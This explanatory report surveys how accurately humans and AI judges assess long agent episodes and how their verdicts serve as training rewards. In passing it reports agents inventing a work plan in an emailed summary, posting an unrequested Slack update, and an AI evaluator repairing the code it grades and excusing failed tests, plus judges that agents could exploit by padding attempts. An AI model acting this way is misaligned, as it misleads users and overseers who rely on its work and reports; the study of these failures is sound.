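At one hour each, 10,000 comparisons would take five person-years, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. At GDPval's first-time rate of 109 minutes and $86 per comparison, they would take about nine person-years and cost $860,000. That estimate uses median wages, which Patwardhan and colleagues think understate what such experienced people cost. Having three people judge every pair would triple the cost.

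Comparing every pair in a group of eight attempts takes 28 comparisons, so 10,000 comparisons would cover only about 357 training tasks, once each. By the time people finish, the policy will have changed and may no longer make the attempts they compared. At these prices, people can't score training attempts directly and can only supply examples for a reward model.

### Turning agreement into an error rate

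Pairs of GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. An automated grader that OpenAI built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Nobody knows the right answers, so estimating accuracy from these agreement rates requires some assumptions.

Suppose that every pair has a better deliverable, that a judge must choose one of the two, and that every judge is right with the same probability p on every pair. Suppose also that judges make their mistakes independently. Two judges then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

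agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.71 gives p = 0.82. (The equation has another solution, 0.18, for judges who are worse than chance.) With p = 0.82, a majority of three judges is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 92%. Under the same assumptions, the automated grader is right about 75% of the time, so it trails a single judge by almost eight points in accuracy, compared with five points in agreement.

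A judge who is right 82% of the time provides at most 0.33 bits of information per comparison, compared with up to one bit from a perfect judge. If each comparison takes an hour, each bit takes at least three hours of expert time.

The assumption that every pair is equally hard is probably wrong, and it strongly affects the estimate of judges' accuracy. If 42% of pairs were so clear that everyone got them right, and the other 58% were so close that everyone guessed, judges would agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the close ones, which again gives 71%. But each judge would be right only 71% of the time, and so would a majority of three, because pooling guesses doesn't help. If judges err independently and never do worse than chance on any pair, 71% agreement is compatible with any average accuracy between 71% and 82%.

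GDPval's pairs varied in difficulty. Agreement was higher for weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". In another 23%, the expert judged the model's version to be the better one. So both the 82% and the 92% for a majority of three look optimistic.

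Ties complicate the calculation. Patwardhan and colleagues score a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and define agreement as 1 minus the difference between two judges' scores. If one judge declares a tie and the other a win, they therefore count as half agreeing. For example, if each judge declared a tie 20% of the time and these ties fell at random, 71% agreement would imply that judges are right in about 89% of the cases where they pick a winner. If both judges always declared ties on the same pairs, the same agreement would imply that they are right in only 76% of those cases.

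Comparisons made during training would also be harder than GDPval's, because two attempts by the same policy are often more alike than a model's work and a professional's. In Zhou, Woo and colleagues' *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three experts agreed almost perfectly when comparing programs for evaluating agents, but one system won 79.5% of the comparisons, so the experts were mostly confirming an obvious difference.

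### Comparing against scoring

Experts could score each attempt against a rubric, a list of criteria worth points, instead of comparing attempts. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried both methods with the same pool of 51 practicing lawyers on 30 legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause in a client's favor. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers and was told to make each one excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including depth and precision. For each task, a lawyer judged three answers, one from each level. Lawyers alternated between tasks where they scored all three answers and tasks where they picked the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. They produced 1,539 scores and 1,530 choices.

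When lawyers compared two answers, they preferred the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. When they scored answers separately, the higher level got the higher score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes and the median score 4.73. Three comparisons therefore took about six minutes, and three scores about fourteen. (The saving depends on the size of the group. At these speeds, comparing every pair among eight answers would take 54 minutes, and scoring all eight would take 38.)

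Yang and colleagues also pooled all the lawyers' judgments on each task and checked whether they put the three levels in the intended order. On a scale where 1 is the perfect order and 0 is no relation, the orderings from comparisons averaged 0.908 and those from scores averaged 0.150. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels, so choices that were individually right two times in three could add up to an almost perfect ranking.

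It is less clear whether the lawyers were responding to quality or length, since the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. Twelve of the lawyers later repeated 300 of their comparisons with the weaker answer rewritten to be longer than the excellent one. They preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

Yang and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. Their model assumes that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. With length balanced, the estimated preference for the excellent answer is 57%, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores, though length may have raised that figure too.

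A longer answer may contain more useful analysis, so this doesn't prove a bias. But the timing makes it hard to rule out that raters skimmed. The two answers in a pair typically differed by about 600 words, which take 2.5 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, longer than the median comparison took.

If lawyers share a preference for length, their errors are not independent, and adding more lawyers makes the majority choice less accurate. Three independent judges who each pick the excellent answer 43.7% of the time will pick it by majority 41% of the time. Agent trajectories and final reports vary in length too, so a reward model trained on comparisons could easily learn to reward length.

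*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, makes two further objections to JudgmentBench. The prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are good at detecting those differences. Nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers. The review adds that a preference alone gives no reasons and no absolute grade. JudgmentBench is therefore decent evidence that comparison is quick and puts short documents in a sensible order, but weak evidence that it beats a good rubric.

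### Whether an attempt failed, and where

Process rewards require finer judgment because someone has to identify which steps helped or hurt. In LongRCA Bench, 22 students looked for the root cause of each failure, defined as the earliest step to introduce a decisive error that was still unrepaired at the end. They already knew that the attempt had failed. At least two students worked independently on each of 294 attempts, which gave 310 pairs of answers.

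The students chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs, came within five steps of each other in 50.3%, and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Many of the attempts involved several agents with different roles, and the students blamed the same role in 66.1% of pairs. They chose the same step 59% of the time when they agreed on the role and 3.8% of the time when they didn't, so much of the disagreement was about which agent had caused the failure.

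People agree much more on whether a computer-use task was completed. In *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten graduate students used a list of requirements to judge attempts by three agents, which were allowed up to 150 steps per task. Depending on the agent, two students gave the same verdict on 89.2% to 98.6% of attempts.

Most of these attempts failed, so two people who wrote "fail" almost every time would also agree almost every time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

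kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the agent with 98.6% agreement, kappa was 0.86, which implies about 90% agreement by chance alone. Across the three agents, kappa ranged from 0.77 to 0.88. Two students who each pick one step out of 150 rarely agree by chance, so the correction would be small and kappa for LongRCA Bench would be close to 0.4. Even after correcting for chance, agreement is higher on whether an agent failed than on where it failed.

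But other studies report much better agreement on where an attempt went wrong. In *CUADebug* (2026), annotators chose exactly the same root-cause step in 85.8% of failed computer-use attempts before discussing their differences. In *TrajAudit* (2026), two annotators reached a kappa of 0.78 on the earliest decisive error in coding attempts that averaged about 52 steps. These figures are close to those for agreement on completion. Length may help explain the lower agreement in LongRCA Bench, where attempts were about three times as long as those in TrajAudit, but the tasks, annotators and definition of a step also differed.

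Discarding cases on which annotators disagree can also make agreement look better than it was. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) started with 110 failed coding attempts and kept the 86 on which at least two of three annotators had chosen the same step. Kappa on those 86 was 0.674. Counting the 24 discarded attempts as complete disagreement would lower it to roughly 0.53. The annotators also started from draft labels produced by an AI model.

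Some disagreement about steps is harmless. In one LongRCA Bench attempt, agents planned a trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale on a budget of $1,200. At steps 73 to 77, one agent recorded five places to stay, and each time took the price for one night as the price for two. The reference answer is step 73, where the mistake first appears. But the agents ended up booking the place from step 74, so a student who chose that step would still have understood the failure. Disagreements this small are fairly rare. Only 31 of the 185 pairs that disagreed were within five steps of each other.

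The evidence supports the claim that agreement is high when the question has explicit criteria and the attempt is short enough to read properly. It doesn't support the broader claim that people agree on whether an attempt succeeded but not on where it went wrong. GDPval's experts saw only results, with no fixed list of requirements, and agreed 71% of the time. On Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, which has rubrics for finance and law answers, two experts agreed 79.6% of the time. A direct test of the broader claim would ask the same people both questions about the same long attempts. Hu and colleagues' annotators judged completion and marked root-cause steps, but the published agreement figures cover only completion.

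Annotators may agree on which step caused a failure and still be wrong. TrajAudit's annotators checked a step by writing a corrected version of it and restarting the agent from there. If the agent then succeeds, the step probably mattered, although other steps may have mattered too.

### Cheaper judging and what it can hide

The simplest way to reduce the work is to judge only the result, as GDPval did. This loses less than one might expect, because reading the earlier steps as they happen often doesn't expose the error. Hu and colleagues' annotators found that, of the failures where the error ever became evident, 60% were ones where it did so only at the final step.

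Some errors don't show in the result. The final itinerary for Fort Lauderdale named the place to stay but not its price, so a reader of the itinerary couldn't tell that flights and two nights there cost $1,230, which was already over budget. In a case from CUA-Recovery, GPT 5.5 was asked to summarize a project document and email the summary to a colleague for approval. It never opened the document, and the specific, well-organized summary it sent contained an invented work plan, collaborators and deadline of June 26.

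Summaries of the trajectory save reading time, but they can repeat the agent's mistakes. An accurate summary of step 74 would show that the agent had recorded a place at $317 for two nights. To notice the problem, the reader would have to go back to the search results and know that the prices were per night. Zhang and colleagues used summaries only for navigation and required students to support every answer with the original record, which is safer but saves less time.

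Having an AI draft the labels saves more work. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, had more than 63,000 steps to annotate. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then reviewed each failed attempt. Agreement between the reviewers, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. But both had seen the same draft, so a plausible mistake in it could have led them to the same wrong answer.

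*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in online services, shows how little raw agreement means when reviewers accept or reject prepared work. Two reviewers judged 500 prepared diagrams of how a fault had spread. They agreed on 97.4% of decisions, but each accepted about 97% of the diagrams, so chance alone would have given 93.6%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.59. The reviewers agreed much less on which diagrams to reject, and those are the decisions that would reveal a bad draft.

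Developers can also send people only the cases that AI judges cannot settle. For *ReCast* (2026), three AI models voted on the root cause of 1,496 failures, and people reviewed the 384 without a usable majority. The models' answer stood for the other 1,112, about three-quarters. If most of the models make the same mistake, no person will review it. Counsel has a similar gap because its annotators checked the errors AI judges had flagged but did not search for errors the judges had missed.

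A blind sample would measure both problems. People would annotate a random selection of attempts from scratch, without drafts or flags, and compare their answers with the quicker labels. At two hours per SWE-bench trajectory, annotating 100 would take 200 hours, or 2% of the time needed for 10,000 one-hour comparisons.

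## How accurately AI judges assess long episodes

At GDPval's rates, 10,000 expert comparisons would cost $860,000. AI judges are much cheaper. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5's verdicts cost about $0.40 per episode on computer tasks with a median length of 121 steps. At that price, judging both attempts in 10,000 pairs would cost about $8,000. Researchers measure how often such verdicts are right by giving judges episodes whose outcomes the researchers already know.

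### A pentagon instead of a triangle

The hardest failures to catch are episodes that look finished but don't match what the user asked for. Lù and colleagues produce such episodes by swapping instructions. Annotators write two closely related tasks that differ in an important requirement, then do both while software records their actions and screenshots. Each recording is a success under its own instruction and a failure under the other.

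In one case, the instruction asked for a logo containing a triangle, made with the graphics programs Inkscape and GIMP. In the 115-step recording shown to the judge, the person drew a pentagon instead, then recolored and exported the logo as requested. A judge that checks only for a finished logo will pass this episode, because the failure is detectable only by comparing the recording with the instruction. When Lù and colleagues withheld the instructions from Qwen 3.6 27B, a model that anyone can download, it passed 98.9% of the recordings, both matched and swapped.

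The 850 recordings total 166 hours, or about 12 minutes each, so they are short even though they contain up to 358 steps. Because people performed the tasks, the benchmark also lacks the loops, crashes and gradual drift common in agents' failures. Making and checking each recording took about seven hours of work, and reviewers still dropped 327 of the 850 intended successes because they couldn't resolve their doubts about them.

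Lù and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the rates at which a judge accepts good episodes and rejects bad ones. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. The table gives results on the main test, a set of 528 episodes chosen because three other models often misjudged them. Its last column is calculated from those two rates for an agent that succeeds in 13% of its attempts, which is OpenAI's March figure for tasks of four to eight hours.

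| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Good episodes accepted | Bad episodes rejected | Accepted attempts that are really good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 80.9% | 71.8% | 90.0% | 52% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, without tools | 77.6% | 93.8% | 61.5% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.0% | 76.7% | 75.4% | 32% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, with tools | 70.4% | 75.3% | 65.4% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5, without tools | 68.6% | 56.4% | 80.7% | 30% |

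Judges with similar balanced accuracy can make very different mistakes. The best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools, rejects more than a quarter of good episodes. Qwen without tools accepts nearly all good episodes but also almost four in ten bad ones. When most attempts fail, even a modest rate of false passes means that a large share of accepted episodes are failures, which is why the last column is so low.

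That column probably understates how well judges do on ordinary agent work, where many failures are easier to spot. On the 683 easier episodes, GPT-5.5 with tools reached 92.6% and Qwen without tools reached 96.0%. But training makes obvious failures rarer, so the remaining ones may come to resemble those in the hard set.

AI judges are particularly bad at identifying side effects. In one episode, the agent posted an unrequested status update to a Slack channel for the whole organization, and Claude Opus 4.7 still called the episode a success. Even GPT-5.5 with tools identified only 24% of such cases as bad side effects, although it often rejected the others under a different label.

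### Finding the right screenshot

A judge with tools can open the action log and choose which screenshots to view. Without tools, it gets the whole episode at once, with every screenshot shrunk to fit. Tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy by 12 points and lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's by seven. On average, GPT-5.5 viewed about 12 screenshots per episode and Qwen viewed six. A judge that views six screenshots out of 121 can easily miss the proof that a task succeeded, and most of Qwen's loss in accuracy came from rejecting more successful episodes.

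This explanation is plausible but unproven, because adding tools also changed how the software presented the episode and managed the model's memory. Qwen scored 71.6% with a second set of tools and only 51.2% with a third, so the problem was not confined to one program.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, an AI judge that follows a set procedure to find evidence instead of leaving the search to the model. It assesses web episodes that range from a handful of steps to hundreds. It writes the success criteria before seeing what the agent did, because a model that wrote the criteria and scored the episode in one go tended to tailor the criteria to the agent's behavior. It then rates how relevant every screenshot is to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones for each. A later pass looks for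 side effects, such as buying a warranty the user never asked for.

The criteria must not overlap, or one early mistake will lower the agent's score several times. They also must not add requirements that the user never stated, as models often did. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of their improvement in agreement with people to better criteria.

### Did the agent work well, and did the user get the result?

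The Universal Verifier gives two verdicts. The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned, ignoring criteria that turned out not to apply:

process score = points earned / points available

The outcome verdict is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent can get a full process score and still fail on outcome, for example if it finds the right product but can't add it to the cart because the site requires a login that the user never supplied. Training on the outcome alone would penalize the agent's competent search, but using only the process score would give full marks to an agent that didn't complete the task.

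Rosset and colleagues compared these verdicts with human labels on two sets of episodes by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Their own experts labeled 140 episodes, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labeled another 106. The Universal Verifier passed 1% of the outcome failures in the first set and 8% in the second, while WebVoyager's earlier judge passed 45% and 60%. But the Universal Verifier also rejected about a third of the real successes in each set.

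The 8% false-pass rate is the better guide to new tasks, because the first set was also used to develop the verifier. The difference matters a lot when successes are rare. If 13% of episodes succeed, 91% of accepted episodes would be real successes at a 1% false-pass rate, but only 56% would be at 8%.

On the Browserbase set, the verifier agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. On outcomes, its kappa with the annotators was 0.58, while theirs with each other was between 0.53 and 0.57. On process, its kappa was 0.43, within the human range of 0.36 to 0.45, though the annotators' own agreement was low there.

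The annotators first judged without seeing the verifier's verdict. After seeing its reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier found failures that people had missed. That is probably true in many cases, because a reason that points to a particular screenshot is easy to check. But as with drafted labels, people can also accept a plausible mistake, so the annotators' blind judgments are better evidence.

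A stronger model was not enough to fix WebVoyager's older judge. Switching the judge to GPT-5.2 reduced its false-pass rate on the first set from 45% to 10%, but raised the rate at which it rejected real successes from 24% to 44%. The choice of judge also changes an agent's measured success rate. On WebVoyager's tasks, Fara-7B's success rate was 74.6% according to the original judge and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier.

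### Judging a whole program

An AI judge can run the software an agent writes, which a judge that only reads screenshots cannot do. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, tests this approach on 104 tasks in which an agent writes a complete code repository from a written specification. Checking one such repository thoroughly can take hundreds of tests, and nobody has written them for most specifications. The researchers used tasks based on existing projects, whose original tests could serve as an approximate answer key.

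The evaluator is an AI agent that turns the specification into a checklist of required functions, checks the repository against each item, and reports the share of items that pass. It also gives an overall score, because some items matter more than others. It judges the finished code, so a longer trajectory gives it more to read only if the agent being evaluated wrote more code.

The evaluator made several mistakes that raised the scores of bad work. In early versions, it often read the code without running it, and passed programs that looked right but didn't work. When the Qwen Team told it to run tests, it tested individual functions and missed failures of the whole repository, such as one file being unable to import another. Sometimes it repaired the code under review and then graded the repaired version. It also ran the tests that the first agent had left in the repository instead of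 writing its own, and excused failed tests by arguing that the program's different behavior was acceptable.

With more careful instructions, Qwen-Plus as the evaluator picked the repository with the best test score on 67.4% of tasks, up from 57.9%. Guessing would get at least 25%, because each task had at most four candidates. That was the fourth version of the instructions; a fifth, with longer lists of prohibitions, scored 59.6%. The Qwen Team concludes that too many rules overwhelm the model, but the evidence is weak. The fifth version ranked pairs of repositories almost exactly as well as the fourth, and with only about 100 tasks, an eight-point difference could be noise.

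The best evaluator, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the top repository 70.4% of the time. Its Kendall's tau was 0.579, which means it ranked 79% of pairs in the same order as the tests, counting ties as half right. But the candidates were probably easier to rank than attempts by a single policy, because they came from several models and the Qwen Team had chosen them to have widely spread test scores.

### What a filter needs and what a reward needs

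Developers can use a judge to filter training data. They collect many attempts, keep the ones the judge passes, and train a model to imitate them. The main danger is passing bad attempts, because the model will imitate those too. Rejecting good attempts does less harm, provided enough remain.

In reinforcement learning, the judge's score becomes the reward for every attempt, including the bad ones. Suppose the judge accepts a share t of good attempts and a share f of bad ones, and its errors are otherwise random. The agent's average reward is then

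average reward = f + (t − f) × success rate

An agent that succeeds more often earns more reward on average, as long as t is larger than f. In that case, random errors multiply the difference in average reward between two agents by t − f, which shrinks the difference but doesn't reverse it.

The GPT-5.5 and Qwen results without tools show that the better judge for providing rewards can differ from the better judge for filtering attempts. On AgentHorizon's hard set, t − f is 0.37 for GPT-5.5 and 0.55 for Qwen, so Qwen gives a reward signal about 50% stronger. But when 13% of attempts succeed, GPT-5.5 filters slightly better: 30% of the attempts it accepts are good, compared with 27% for Qwen. The formula stops applying once reward hacking begins, because the judge's errors are then no longer random.

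An evaluator that gives every attempt at a task 4 out of 10 may be right that none is good, but identical scores give GRPO no training signal. *The Verification Horizon* therefore recommends that a judge used in reinforcement learning rank attempts correctly and give them scores far enough apart to distinguish them.

A judge can work well as a filter even if it is worse at picking the best attempt at a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro picked the best repository on only 54.5% of tasks, against 67.3% for Qwen 3.7 Plus. Yet the repositories that DeepSeek scored 8 or higher passed 61.1% of their tests on average, compared with 59.5% for Qwen's selection. One possible reason is that the filter pools repositories from all tasks, so a judge that gives high scores on easy tasks will select repositories with good test results even if it can't tell which attempt at a given task is better. Scoring easy tasks highly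 doesn't help GRPO, because GRPO compares attempts at the same task.

The Qwen Team also tested the filter by training a model. An in-house model wrote repositories from new specifications, and simple rules removed broken attempts, leaving 19,050. The same in-house model then scored them, and the researchers kept those that got at least 8. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.6 Turbo, which had scored 11.41 before training, on three different sets:

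| Training data | Number of attempts | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Attempts that the evaluator passed | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| All attempts | 19,050 | 24.75 |

Training on filtered data scored 1.91 points higher than training on a random sample of the same size. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because scores varied by about as much during training. The model trained on all the data scored 23.14 at one checkpoint, 21.15 at the next and 24.75 at the last. At the first checkpoint, the model trained on filtered data also scored lower than the one trained on the random sample.

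Training on all the attempts gave the best final result, though it took 600 steps instead of 426. Filtering saved some training compute, but developers still had to generate all 19,050 attempts and pay to judge them. For tasks that take an agent hours, generating the attempts may well be the larger expense, which would make it hard to justify discarding half of them for a gain of this size.

### Comparing two trajectories

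A judge that compares two attempts has to consider both at once. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of tool-use trajectories. The tasks include planning, recovering from tool errors and refusing unsafe requests. One attempt in each pair is better, and the other often has a subtle flaw, such as an overlooked budget or a result that no tool returned. The trajectories average 10.6 turns, and the longest has 64.

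The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0% across the kinds of task, where guessing gives 50%. A reward model with 70 billion parameters averaged 69.2%. On the hardest planning tasks, which average about 21 turns, the best result was 68.8%, and GPT-5 scored only 45.8%. The labels came mostly from a panel of AI judges. Two people independently checked 291 of the pairs and agreed well with each other (kappa between 0.71 and 0.86), so the labels are usable, but the scores still largely measure how often the tested judges agree with other AI judges.

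Wang and colleagues report that accuracy falls sharply with length. Their figures by number of turns are less clear:

| Turns | AI judges | Reward models that score each attempt alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

AI judges did better on the longest trajectories than on the shortest ones. The mix of tasks probably explains part of this, since the shortest trajectories come largely from tasks where the right choice is to use no tool, and many judges are bad at those. But the reward models were close to chance on trajectories longer than 30 turns.

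The sharp fall appears when Wang and colleagues sort the pairs by number of tokens instead. Above 32,000 tokens, several AI judges did worse than chance. But even on the hardest planning tasks, trajectories average about 6,500 tokens, and the longest in the benchmark has just under 30,000. Very few pairs can be longer than 32,000 tokens, so the results above that length are weak evidence of a trend. Agent episodes of 100,000 to 500,000 tokens are far longer than any in this test.

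*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, though the judges compared two answers about a long document rather than two trajectories. The four models in the first experiment did well on inputs under 1,000 tokens, but all scored below 50% at 4,000 tokens, and one scored 0% at the greatest length. Guessing would score about 50%, so poor judgment alone can't explain these results. Tang and colleagues found that models often failed to give an answer in the required form.

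Training can improve a judge's accuracy on long inputs. To get reliable labels for such inputs, Tang and colleagues had a strong model judge only the relevant passages, then padded those passages with the rest of the text. Training on these examples raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 31.3 to 38.6. Guessing gives 37.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.9. A second stage of training, which taught the model to give explanations that matched its judgments, raised its score to 43.9. These models are more than a year old, and current ones handle long inputs better, so the scores don't measure what judges can do today. They are still a reason to test a judge on inputs as long as the ones it will assess in use.

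Several of the errors that judges made on Plan-RewardBench would be easy for an agent to exploit. Judges tended to prefer attempts with more tool calls, even when the agent could have answered directly. They also gave credit for retrying after an error when the agent had only repeated the failed call. An agent trained on these preferences could raise its reward by making its attempts longer.

Still, a judge that is right 70% of the time can be useful when nobody trains against it. On a separate tool-use benchmark, Wang and colleagues had judges choose among four attempts at each task. Random choice scored 49.3 and Qwen-Plus's choices scored 55.1. A judge that always picked a successful attempt when there was one would have scored 61.5, so Qwen-Plus achieved about half of the possible gain over random choice.

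### When there is no test to fall back on

All the judges discussed so far assess work whose result can be checked, at least in principle. Research work, such as a research proposal, has a checkable result much less often. Proposals are also far shorter than agent trajectories, so testing judges on them measures how well they judge quality without the added difficulty of a long record.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when counting only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only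 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate human agreement on these at 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The other models did no better than chance. By comparison, when GDPval's automated grader judged finished professional work, its rate of agreement with experts was within five percentage points of the experts' rate of agreement with each other.

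More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at low effort and 60% at the highest. But irrelevant features still influenced the models. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were told not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

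*The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which uses 502 two-choice questions to test judgment in long research and engineering tasks, also found that swapping the options changed many models' answers. It therefore counts an answer as correct only if the model gives it in both orders. Under that rule, a model that guesses independently each time scores 25%, and one that always picks the first option scores zero. A developer who uses comparisons as rewards needs at least to judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments.

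The human labels in *TASTE* are also imperfect. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might occasionally have been right.

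Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this kind of judgment, although both were among the best models on general agent benchmarks. The lowest score was about 41%, but with 19 models and only 92 pairs, guessing alone could produce a score that low, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model systematically prefers the worse proposal.

A judge might also favor work by its own model. *Preference Leakage* (2025), cited by Lù and colleagues, found that AI judges are biased toward models related to them. This bias would matter in training whenever the judge and the agent are versions of the same model. If every attempt in a group comes from that model, the bias may largely cancel out. But the judge could still mark down an attempt that departs from the model's usual habits, even when the departure is an improvement.

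## Training on comparisons between whole attempts

An AI judge that is wrong a third of the time can still improve an agent, provided that its mistakes aren't all in the same direction and that training doesn't rely on it too heavily. Several experiments in 2026 tested this by turning an AI judge's comparisons into a reward and measuring the resulting agent. None used episodes that lasted hours. In the experiment closest to real software work, episodes averaged about 18 minutes.

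### A small bonus for the better failures

Behavioral Self-Rewarding, the method that Wu and colleagues tested on software bugs, ranks failed attempts so that the agent can learn even from a group in which every attempt fails. The judge is the same model that is being trained. For each bug, training goes through these steps:

1. The agent makes eight attempts, and the tests sort them into passes and failures.
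2. The judge compares pairs of attempts with the same test result. It picks the better one and marks its preference as slight, clear or strong. For failures, its instructions ask which attempt got closer to the real bug, gathered useful evidence and made sensible edits. They tell it to ignore confidence and writing style.
3. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the choices into one score per attempt. A strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one.
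4. The method subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation. Any attempt within half a standard deviation of the mean gets zero. For the others, a curve that flattens out limits the influence of extreme scores.
5. The method centers the remaining scores on zero, rescales them so that the largest is 1 or −1, and multiplies them by 0.15. It adds the result to the test reward.

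A failure can therefore receive at most 0.15, while a pass receives 1, so the judge can never raise a failure's reward above that of a pass. Passes can also have a bonus, and the guarantee still holds if the two maximum bonuses add up to less than 1. In the main experiments, only failures had a bonus.

For example, four failed attempts might have fitted scores of 1.0, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.0. Their standard deviation is 0.83, so the standardized scores are 1.20, 0.24, −0.24 and −1.20. The middle two are too close to the mean, so their bonuses are zero. The outer two are equal and opposite, and get bonuses of +0.15 and −0.15.

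These steps ignore small differences only in a relative sense, so making the fitted scores a hundred times smaller would not change the bonuses. When a group has only two failures, the winner of their one comparison always gets the full +0.15, even if the judge marked the preference as slight. Centering can also leave the best failure with no bonus. If one failure out of eight is clearly better and the other seven are about equal, only that one's score lies outside the zone around the mean, and centering a single score on itself gives zero.

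### How far the judge can move the policy

The effect of a 0.15 bonus depends on how training computes the advantage, as well as on the bonus's size relative to the reward of 1 for passing. In the example, the four rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.106. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the best failed attempt gets an advantage of 0.15 / 0.106, or about 1.41. A leave-one-out baseline subtracts the average of the other three rewards, which is −0.05, and gives an advantage of 0.20.

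With GRPO, the failed attempt that the judge scores highest therefore gets 82% of the advantage that a single pass among three plain failures would get. With the leave-one-out baseline, it gets 20%. If a developer using GRPO distrusted the judge and lowered the 0.15 to 0.01, the advantages in a group where every attempt fails would barely change.

Wu and colleagues trained with the leave-one-out baseline, so capping the bonus did limit the judge's influence. That was probably wise, because the judge was weak. Every ten training steps, they took 200 of the judge's comparisons and had a stronger model, Kimi K2.5, judge the same pairs. Agreement was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7 on a measure where guessing scores about 0.5, and later in training it declined somewhat.

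### What the bonus achieved

The experiments compared training on test results alone with training on test results plus the bonus, using two open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The figures are the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three evaluation runs.

| Model and training steps | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench-Live Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 270 steps | 31.0 → 33.2 | 7.1 → 8.7 | 7.1 → 7.9 |
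| 14B, 400 steps | 32.1 → 34.7 | 6.3 → 8.1 | 6.7 → 8.2 |
| 32B, 270 steps | 34.4 → 35.5 | 7.7 → 8.6 | 4.9 → 5.6 |

Results were better with the bonus in all nine comparisons, which is more persuasive than any single comparison. The gains on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, amount to two to four extra successes in 267 attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, the standard deviation across three evaluation runs of the same trained model was about one point, which doesn't measure how much the result would change if someone repeated the training.

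Judging added about 20% to training time, so 270 steps with the bonus take roughly as long as 324 without it. The 14B model did better after 270 steps with the bonus (33.2%) than after 400 without it (32.1%), so the extra time doesn't explain the gain.

A control experiment replaced the judge's bonuses with random ones of the same size. The 14B model solved 31.0% of tasks with no bonus, 30.9% with random bonuses and 33.2% with real ones. The share of tasks it solved at least once in three tries was 45.0% with no bonus, 42.8% with random bonuses and 46.6% with real ones. The judge's choices therefore contained useful information. The control also suggests that bonuses this small do little harm to average accuracy when the judge's choices are no better than random.

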